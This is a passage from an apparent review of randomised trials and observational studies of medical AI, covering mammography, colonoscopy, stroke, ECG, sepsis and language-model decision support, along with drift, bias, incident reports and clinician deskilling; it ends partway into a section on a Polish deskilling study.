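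Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used software called Transpara to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. On examinations scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw only after first looking at the images without the marks. Radiologists were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

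Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, or 44% fewer with AI. The reduction was the same in the full trial. The table combines detection rates from Sánchez with the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in the Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

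| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to show that the AI system was not appreciably worse, and the team had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial met its target, though it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

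The trial also does not show that AI-supported screening saves lives, since deaths were not among its outcomes. Adding the first two rows of the table gives 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so roughly 1.2 per 1,000 were probably present but undiagnosed in the second group. Later screening will find some of these, perhaps when they are harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary surgery. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the sensitivity figure, because they count as correct detections.

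*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, leans towards the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but in the interim results 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. Overdiagnosis is a greater worry for these cancers.

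MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader of most mammograms. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test whether AI could replace the first reader. The trial also used a single reading centre, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

### From polyps to deaths

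During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the same video and highlights possible polyps as they appear. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR). It rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial, with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, with 1,058 patients. Doctors were using the AI when these rates were measured, so the results don't show how they perform after it is switched off. In the first trial, the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, which are less likely than large ones to become cancer soon.

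An American Gastroenterological Association guideline panel estimated that the software would prevent 11 bowel cancers and two deaths for every 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*. The panel rated the evidence as very uncertain because most trials had counted polyps rather than cancers, and it declined to recommend for or against the software.

Preventing two deaths per 10,000 people could still be worthwhile in a programme that screens millions, but the benefit would be very hard to confirm in a trial. A trial needs only about 200 patients per group to detect an increase in the adenoma detection rate from 40% to 54%. If 20 people in 10,000 would otherwise die of bowel cancer, a trial would need about 760,000 people per group, followed for many years, to show that AI reduces this to 18. For screening tools, hospitals will therefore probably have to keep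 relying on surrogate outcomes and on models that use them to estimate deaths.

### Stroke

Deaths and disability are much more common after a stroke, so smaller trials can provide some evidence about them. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the programs that alert stroke teams to a blocked artery. Its alerts usually reach the team's phones within five minutes, through an app where members can view the scan and message one another.

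The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and the hospitals switch it on one after another in random order. For much of the trial, some hospitals have the software and others do not, so researchers can separate its effect from a general trend. Stroke centres are always trying to treat patients faster, so researchers who compared only before and after would have credited the software with any improvement. Randomising individual patients was not feasible because emergency teams need to know whether to expect an alert.

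Four hospitals in the Houston area activated the software one at a time, six weeks apart. The order was not completely random, because the main academic hospital, which had many trainees to prepare, was set to go last. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure had been 100 minutes. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI, since the messaging may have helped, and teams may have hurried because colleagues could now see how long they were taking.

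Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%). The 11 minutes saved probably don't explain such a large drop. The figures are unadjusted, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for them. Patients treated after activation had somewhat less brain damage on their first scan, and fewer had a blockage in the carotid artery, which is associated with a higher risk of death. The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not differ significantly (42% with the software and 32% without). The trial included only people who had the procedure, so it provides no evidence about patients whose blocked artery the software missed.

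A later non-randomised study, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, likewise found that patients were treated faster but their outcomes did not measurably improve.

A much larger Chinese trial, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026), tested a system that analysed scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The trial included 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals, about half of which received the system. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in those hospitals had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular causes, compared with 3.9% in the others. At a year, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

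These results make sense if the system mainly improved prevention. Patients could enter the trial up to seven days after their stroke, when it was too late for most emergency treatment and much of the damage was done. Preventing ten further events per 1,000 patients is a real benefit, but it would hardly change how many are disabled overall. The size of the fall in events is more puzzling. Events fell by a quarter, while the share of recommended care that patients received rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%. Either this measure leaves out what helped, or differences between the hospitals explain some of the gap in events. BMJ Group, which publishes the trial's journal, says that differences in care, including outpatient care, may have affected the findings. It also lists a technology company among the funders.

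### Electrocardiograms

Outside stroke, few trials have tested AI in hospital emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases up to the end of May 2026 for AI tools that advised clinicians in general adult medicine, including emergency departments. It found six randomised trials. One was Goh's experiment with written cases. The other five involved real patients, but only one of those had deaths as its main outcome.

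In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They randomised 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. When the AI predicted a high risk of death, it sent the doctor a warning only if the patient was in the alert group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

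This trial is the best evidence so far that an AI warning can save lives in hospital, but its result is only just statistically significant. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result inconclusive.

It is also unclear how the warnings worked, since they flagged patients as being in danger but did not recommend any action. High-risk patients in the alert group did receive more intensive care. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the alert group died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Few heart treatments reduce deaths by that much, and the result rests on small numbers. The AI rated roughly a tenth of patients as high-risk, which would mean about two deaths in the alert group and 19 in the control group, so luck has probably exaggerated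 the effect. Lin and colleagues also disclose that 13 of them may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Another team should repeat the trial, preferably in another country.

A warning can also improve diagnosis without affecting survival. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of an AI that checked 13,631 hospital patients for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Doctors diagnosed this in 1.5% of patients when they had the AI's results and 1.1% when they didn't, but 30-day deaths were about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Taj and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because the researchers changed the definition of the main outcome and the follow-up period, and updated the public registration only after data collection had ended. Thirty days is also a short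 time for a new diagnosis of heart failure to affect survival.

For a heart attack, the likely benefit of AI is faster treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises a trial with 43,234 patients in which AI searched ECGs for the kind of heart attack that needs an artery opened immediately. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure was 82 minutes with AI alerts and 96 without. The 14-minute difference matters because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked. Time to the procedure is a surrogate outcome, but its link to survival is well understood, unlike that of detecting tiny polyps.

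### Sepsis alerts

Taj and colleagues found two randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts, both small. One tested an alert that also notified a pharmacist, in 598 patients with sepsis at an American emergency department. The alert cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the four weeks after arrival, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. This measure is more meaningful than a treatment time, because both death and a long hospital stay lower it.

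The other trial, in Thailand, compared an AI alert with an older alert based on fixed rules, in 574 patients. With the AI, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the older alert, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital already treated patients quickly and had an alert, so there was less room for improvement. The researchers randomised shifts instead of patients, and staff knew which alert they had, which could have introduced some bias.

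The review found fewer deaths in some studies, but neither trial was one of them. With about 300 patients per group, only a very large effect on deaths would have shown up. The sepsis studies that report fewer deaths observed hospitals using alerts but did not randomise anyone, so other changes in care could explain the benefit.

Both trials also analysed only patients who had sepsis. False alarms affect patients without sepsis, for example by leading doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics or spend time with the wrong patients. A full test would randomise everyone the software monitors and count deaths among all of them.

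### The Kenyan trial of a language model

Ranji's example of better records without better health comes from a trial of an LLM at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. For half of the officers, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red light with advice, which they could ignore. The tool cost about four US cents per patient.

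The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the LLM (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio favoured the LLM (0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the LLM patients and 9% of the other patients, while another supplied 2% and 13%. For example, the LLM could lower failures from 3% to 2.5% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at a clinic with healthier ones. If three-quarters of the LLM patients but a quarter of the others attended the first clinic, the overall failure rates would be about 2.1% with the LLM and 1.5% without it, even though it helped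 at both clinics. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted result is the better guide, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

A panel of physicians who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes found clear improvements with the LLM. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An earlier non-randomised study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, patients in the trial did not clearly do better, and there are several possible reasons for this.

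The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Its designers had assumed the LLM would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. They ended up estimating about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the formula above, with the team's own allowance for clustering, confirming an effect that small would take about 16,500 patients per group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

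The officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, which signal critical concerns, and judged the LLM's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices were presumably failures to follow good advice. The clinics in the earlier study had encouraged staff to use the tool, whereas the trial left the decision to them. Following all the advice would not have been safe either, because the panel considered 4.2% of it at least somewhat unsafe.

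Better notes may also make the improvement in care look larger than it was. The officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so a note could contain a good diagnosis or plan even if the patient's treatment changed little. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics or in the management of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

Most of the trial's patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, 98% of those treated without the LLM avoided treatment failure, and the clinics already audited their staff's work. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral on arrival. Fourteen patients in the LLM group died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the other group, far too few to show a difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against using LLMs in life-threatening decisions.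 It also used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, although a better model alone would not make the officers follow its advice.

### Systems that act with little or no approval

In all of these trials a clinician still made the decision. The main evidence for an autonomous system comes from a study of the diabetic eye-screening software, which examines photographs of the retina for damage that can lead to blindness. Sánchez reports that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 people, which met the targets set for FDA approval.

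This study measured accuracy and did not compare the outcomes of randomised groups, though people often call it a trial. It shows that the software misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, but not whether fewer people go blind when clinics use it. That depends on how many would otherwise have gone unscreened, and on whether those with a positive result see a specialist. A missed case is less dangerous here than in an emergency, because the disease usually progresses slowly and another screening may catch it.

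The insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite did randomise patients. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the AI, while fewer than half of the standard-care group had reached it after eight weeks. Much of the advantage probably arises because software can collect blood sugar readings every day, while a clinic may change the dose only at appointments. Reaching the right dose is again a surrogate outcome, here for avoiding the harm that years of high blood sugar do. The immediate danger is an overdose, which can kill by lowering blood sugar too far. A trial that measures days to the right dose is not designed to show how often overdoses happen.

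### The comparison nobody has made

A trial to settle whether human sign-off makes an accurate AI safer would need three groups: AI alone, doctors alone, and doctors with the AI. None of the trials above compared all three for a life-threatening decision, and the reviews by Sánchez and Taj and colleagues describe none that did. The second review covered only tools that advise clinicians, so it could not have included an autonomous system. Nearly all the randomised evidence therefore concerns whether doctors do better with AI than without it.

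Earlier breast-screening studies suggest how AI might perform alone. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which the highest of Transpara's ten risk scores covered 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and 45% of the interval cancers, which they did not find. An AI that recalled every woman with that score would catch many cancers that radiologists miss, and miss some that they find. But it would recall about 10% of women, compared with about 2% in the trial, so at that threshold radiologists mainly prevent false alarms. A higher threshold would mean fewer recalls but more missed cancers, and only a trial could show which threshold best balances the two.

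A three-group trial of AI in emergency care is feasible. Suspected sepsis would be a reasonable first condition to test, because doctors can stop an unnecessary antibiotic the next day. In one group, nurses would give the first dose as soon as the AI raised an alert, unless the patient had an allergy or another reason to avoid the drug. In the second, a doctor would have to approve the dose first, and in the third there would be no AI. If about 10% of patients died, detecting a difference of one percentage point between two groups would require roughly 14,000 patients per group, or 42,000 in all. Randomising by hospital would require more, but the MASAI breast-screening trial recruited more than 84,000 women in 20 months.

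## AI systems observed in use, and reports of harm

Hospitals installed sepsis alerts such as the Epic Sepsis Model without waiting for a trial like that, or even for an outside test. Most of what is known about such systems comes from studies done after hospitals began using them, and from reports by people who believe that an AI harmed a patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses data already in each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63.

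The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

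At Michigan, about 66 patients had sepsis in every 1,000 hospital stays. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, which is the 33% sensitivity that Sánchez cites. It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so only 22 of the 181 flagged patients had the disease, a positive predictive value of 12%.

Doctors had given about 17 of those 22 patients antibiotics in good time anyway, so the alert could have made a difference for about five patients per 1,000, or one for every 38 flagged.

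Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would then miss more. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic's stronger argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a substantial number for one health system in under a year, provided that staff still paid attention to the alerts.

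Epic's figures were higher partly because it counted sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who accepted Epic's analysis but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not show precisely whether or when a patient became septic.

The first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may be correct but is of little use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. This fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

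Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools put the average at 0.65 but found that chance explained almost none of the variation between results. A hospital therefore could not have learned much about its own alerts from the average.

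### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted the current international definition of sepsis, which did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

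The table shows three sets of results as patients per 1,000 hospital stays or visits. The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so the first two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Per 1,000 | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth, Cleveland, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Caught | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |
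| False alarms | 159 | 163 | 43 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The new model is an improvement, but it still raises many false alarms and performs much better in some hospitals than in others. It was weakest at the two large referral centres, where patients are more complicated and sepsis more often begins after admission. For true cases, the alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site, which is enough time to help if someone acts on it.

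The Michigan column also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis before the new model could give a reliable score, which takes an hour unless a blood count is available sooner. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%. Doctors had probably recognised many of them on arrival, though, so the practical loss may be smaller.

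The hospitals were already using the alerts, which could have affected the results. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The model would then appear to have predicted a case that was counted partly because of its alert. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

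The study did not measure whether patients survived more often. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A sepsis system linked to fewer deaths

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive-care doctors, has a better record. Roy Adams and his colleagues followed its use in five hospitals over two years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how they compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjusting for severity of illness, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching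 AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, these figures imply death rates of about 14% in the first group and about 18% in the second.

The study did not randomise patients, although it is sometimes called a trial. All the patients had the alert, so the study compares quick responses to it with slow ones. It cannot show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS.

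It is also unclear whether the quick response saved the patients. Freethink mentions that staff may have taken longer to confirm alerts when the care team was small or overwhelmed, and those conditions could affect survival with or without an alert. Suppose 500 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, when 12% die, and 500 equally ill patients arrive on overloaded shifts, when 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 40% on overloaded ones. The prompt group then has 600 patients and 88 deaths (14.7%), and the slow group has 400 patients and 72 deaths (18%). The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, even though confirming alerts quickly saved nobody in this example.

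Adjusting for severity of illness would not remove that gap, because patients on both kinds of shift were equally ill. Adams told Freethink that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible, but researchers can adjust only for what someone recorded. The difficulty of the diagnosis is another possible explanation. A patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure gets a quick confirmation, while one with vague symptoms may wait longer and also be harder to treat.

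The result still has some value, because earlier antibiotics are a plausible way to save lives in sepsis, and a fall in deaths of this size is what one would hope to see if the alerts worked. Switching TREWS on in hospitals in random order, as the Houston stroke trial did with its software, would be a much better test. Taj and colleagues found two randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts, but they were too small to settle whether the alerts reduce deaths. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported fewer hospital deaths in a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia, but the alert it tested applied a few simple criteria and did not use AI.

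### How performance decays unseen

A model that passes its first test can get worse without any change to its software, because the patients and the data change. This is usually called drift, and COVID-19 caused a clear case. Many patients with the virus had fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the jump in sepsis alerts that followed. Mayo Clinic Platform attributes a fall in the Epic model's predictive value to changes in the patient population during the pandemic.

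Changes in equipment or coding can have the same effect. A new scanner may produce slightly sharper or darker images than those the AI learned from. If a laboratory renames a blood test, the result may stop reaching the model, which may then treat the missing value as normal. Scores would still appear on screen as usual for every patient.

Clinicians see one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell when a sepsis alert has begun to miss more cases. A hospital that keeps count would need about 400 sepsis cases from before the change and 400 from after it to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50%, by the sample-size formula used for trials. MetroHealth, with roughly 150 cases a month, would collect the later 400 in under three months. A hospital with 20 cases a month would need 20 months, during which the alert would miss about 40 more patients than before. Small hospitals would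 probably do better to watch for changes in the alert's inputs, such as a blood test that suddenly goes missing from most records, because these show up within days.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Average accuracy can also hide much worse performance for one group of patients. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The audit examined the records of 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted.

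In a simulation, the team replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, and the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital had made this change and measured the results, but the simulation shows how large the effect of one design choice can be. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, so testing its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem.

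Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model for similar gaps. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they found no major differences that depended on age, sex, race or ethnicity alone. However, their definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, and the model was trained on those doctors' records, both the alert and their check could miss the same patients.

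### AI and physicians in a virtual clinic

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI made by K Health asked each patient about 25 questions by chat and read the patient's medical record. When its confidence was high enough, it recommended a diagnosis and treatment before the patient spoke to a physician by video. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, examines how the researchers selected the visits and graded the results.

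The researchers began with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 that involved common complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. They removed 94 with incomplete records, then 133 of the remaining 639 (21%) because the AI's confidence was too low for it to give advice. They also removed 45 visits in which the clinician was not a physician, which left 461.

The AI and the physician agreed fully in 262 of these. Physician graders examined all 199 disagreements and a sample of the agreements. They rated 86% of the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable, compared with 79% of the physicians'. In 111 of the disagreements, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse recommendation was the physician's in 71 of those cases and the AI's in 40.

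The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study and took part in the grading, and eight of its employees were among the authors. The judgements were also difficult. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two graders differed so much that a third was needed. If 16 of the 111 verdicts had gone the other way, the physicians would have been slightly ahead.

Shahriar's other main objection is that the AI gave no advice in a fifth of cases, even after the researchers had selected simple ones. A reader commented that any doctor would look stellar if allowed to leave out the cases they were unsure of. That is a little unfair, since the researchers also left those visits out of the physicians' results. A hospital that wants to pass only the doubtful cases to doctors also needs an AI that can identify them. But that arrangement depends on whether the AI would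 have been wrong more often in the 133 visits where it gave no advice, and on how well the physicians handled those visits, and the study shows neither.

The result is encouraging for coughs and urinary infections, but it offers little evidence about life-threatening decisions. People with crushing chest pain or a drooping face seldom book video appointments, and the researchers compared recommendations without showing whether patients recovered sooner.

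### The sinus operations in Texas

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) reports that Erin Ralph had an operation in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022 to widen a blocked sinus. The surgeon used the TruDi Navigation System, which shows where the instruments are inside the patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, had announced in 2021 that the software now included AI. The AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

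Ralph's lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the resulting clot led to a stroke. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a second suit, by Donna Fernihough, who had a stroke after the same surgeon used TruDi in May 2023. Her suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit.

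Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and any injury. Both cases were still under way when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

Before she sued, Ralph asked to question Acclarent to find out whether she had a case. She was considering three possible causes: the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the navigation system. Her lawyer told the trial court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", while the monitoring company's representative indicated that everything had seemed to work properly.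 An appeals court refused her request in June 2024, in an opinion by Walker (2024), *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*. The court ruled only on whether she had shown a need for the questioning, not on who was at fault.

The record shows that the surgeon used the system and that Ralph was injured. The parties dispute whether the display was wrong, whether the AI caused the error, and whether a surgeon should have noticed it. The last question would matter even if the first two were settled in Ralph's favour. Surgeons use navigation because they cannot see the artery, so it is hard for them to check the display by eye.

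### Why incident reports give no rates

Reuters also counted reports to the FDA about TruDi. The agency received eight reports in about three years before the device had AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly the four years after, it received at least 100, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. These counts alone don't show whether the device failed more often with AI, because calculating a failure rate requires a reliable count of failures and the number of times surgeons used the device.

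The yearly number of reports about TruDi rose about ninefold. The number of reports per operation rose less than that if surgeons also used TruDi more often, and did not change if they used it nine times as often. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events that they would not have reported before.

The count of failures is unreliable too. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot by themselves establish blame. Similarly, Integra says that a report shows only that the system was in use when something went wrong. In at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. That is the manufacturer's own judgement, but the reports are weak evidence until someone with access to the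 recordings has assessed them.

Other failures never reach a database. A doctor who receives no sepsis alert, unlike a surgeon whose patient's artery bursts, has no reason to suspect the software. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI leads to a patient not receiving appropriate care. Researchers found the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the Epic model missed at Michigan by reviewing everyone's records, including those of patients who had triggered no alert.

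Incident reports are useful as warnings, because a cluster of similar complaints can show investigators where to look. Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, since a company or regulator has decided that something needs fixing. A research letter cited by Reuters linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, of which 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. In England, Sánchez reports, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

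### When the computers go down

No study has measured what happens to patients when a hospital loses a diagnostic AI that its staff depend on. The closest evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched attacks on American hospitals with the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients a hospital treated fell by about a fifth. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. Those patients were a sensible group to study because they had been admitted before anyone knew about the attack. Comparing new arrivals would have been misleading, since ambulances take many patients elsewhere.

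Those diverted patients strained other hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighbouring health system in 2021. Compared with the weeks before the attack, the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 minutes to 31, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The two departments' own computers worked throughout. A hospital that plans to send patients to its neighbours when its AI fails should therefore find out whether they rely on the same supplier, because a single fault could then disable the AI at all of them.

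Ransomware attacks are an imperfect guide to what happens when a hospital loses an AI. An attack can cut off patient records, laboratory results and scans all at once, so losing only a sepsis alert should do much less harm. But the comparison may also be too reassuring, because doctors who lose their computers can still recognise a septic patient at the bedside only if they have kept the skill.

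## Studies of whether clinicians lose skills or never acquire them

The best evidence on whether AI weakens doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy. A colonoscopy is seldom an emergency, but it suits this research because hospitals already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and can switch off the polyp-detection software without changing anything else. Teams in Poland, Norway and Japan have measured how well doctors find polyps without AI after getting used to it, and only the Polish team found a decline.

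### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, from about three months before and three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors had it on some days and not on others. The team left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

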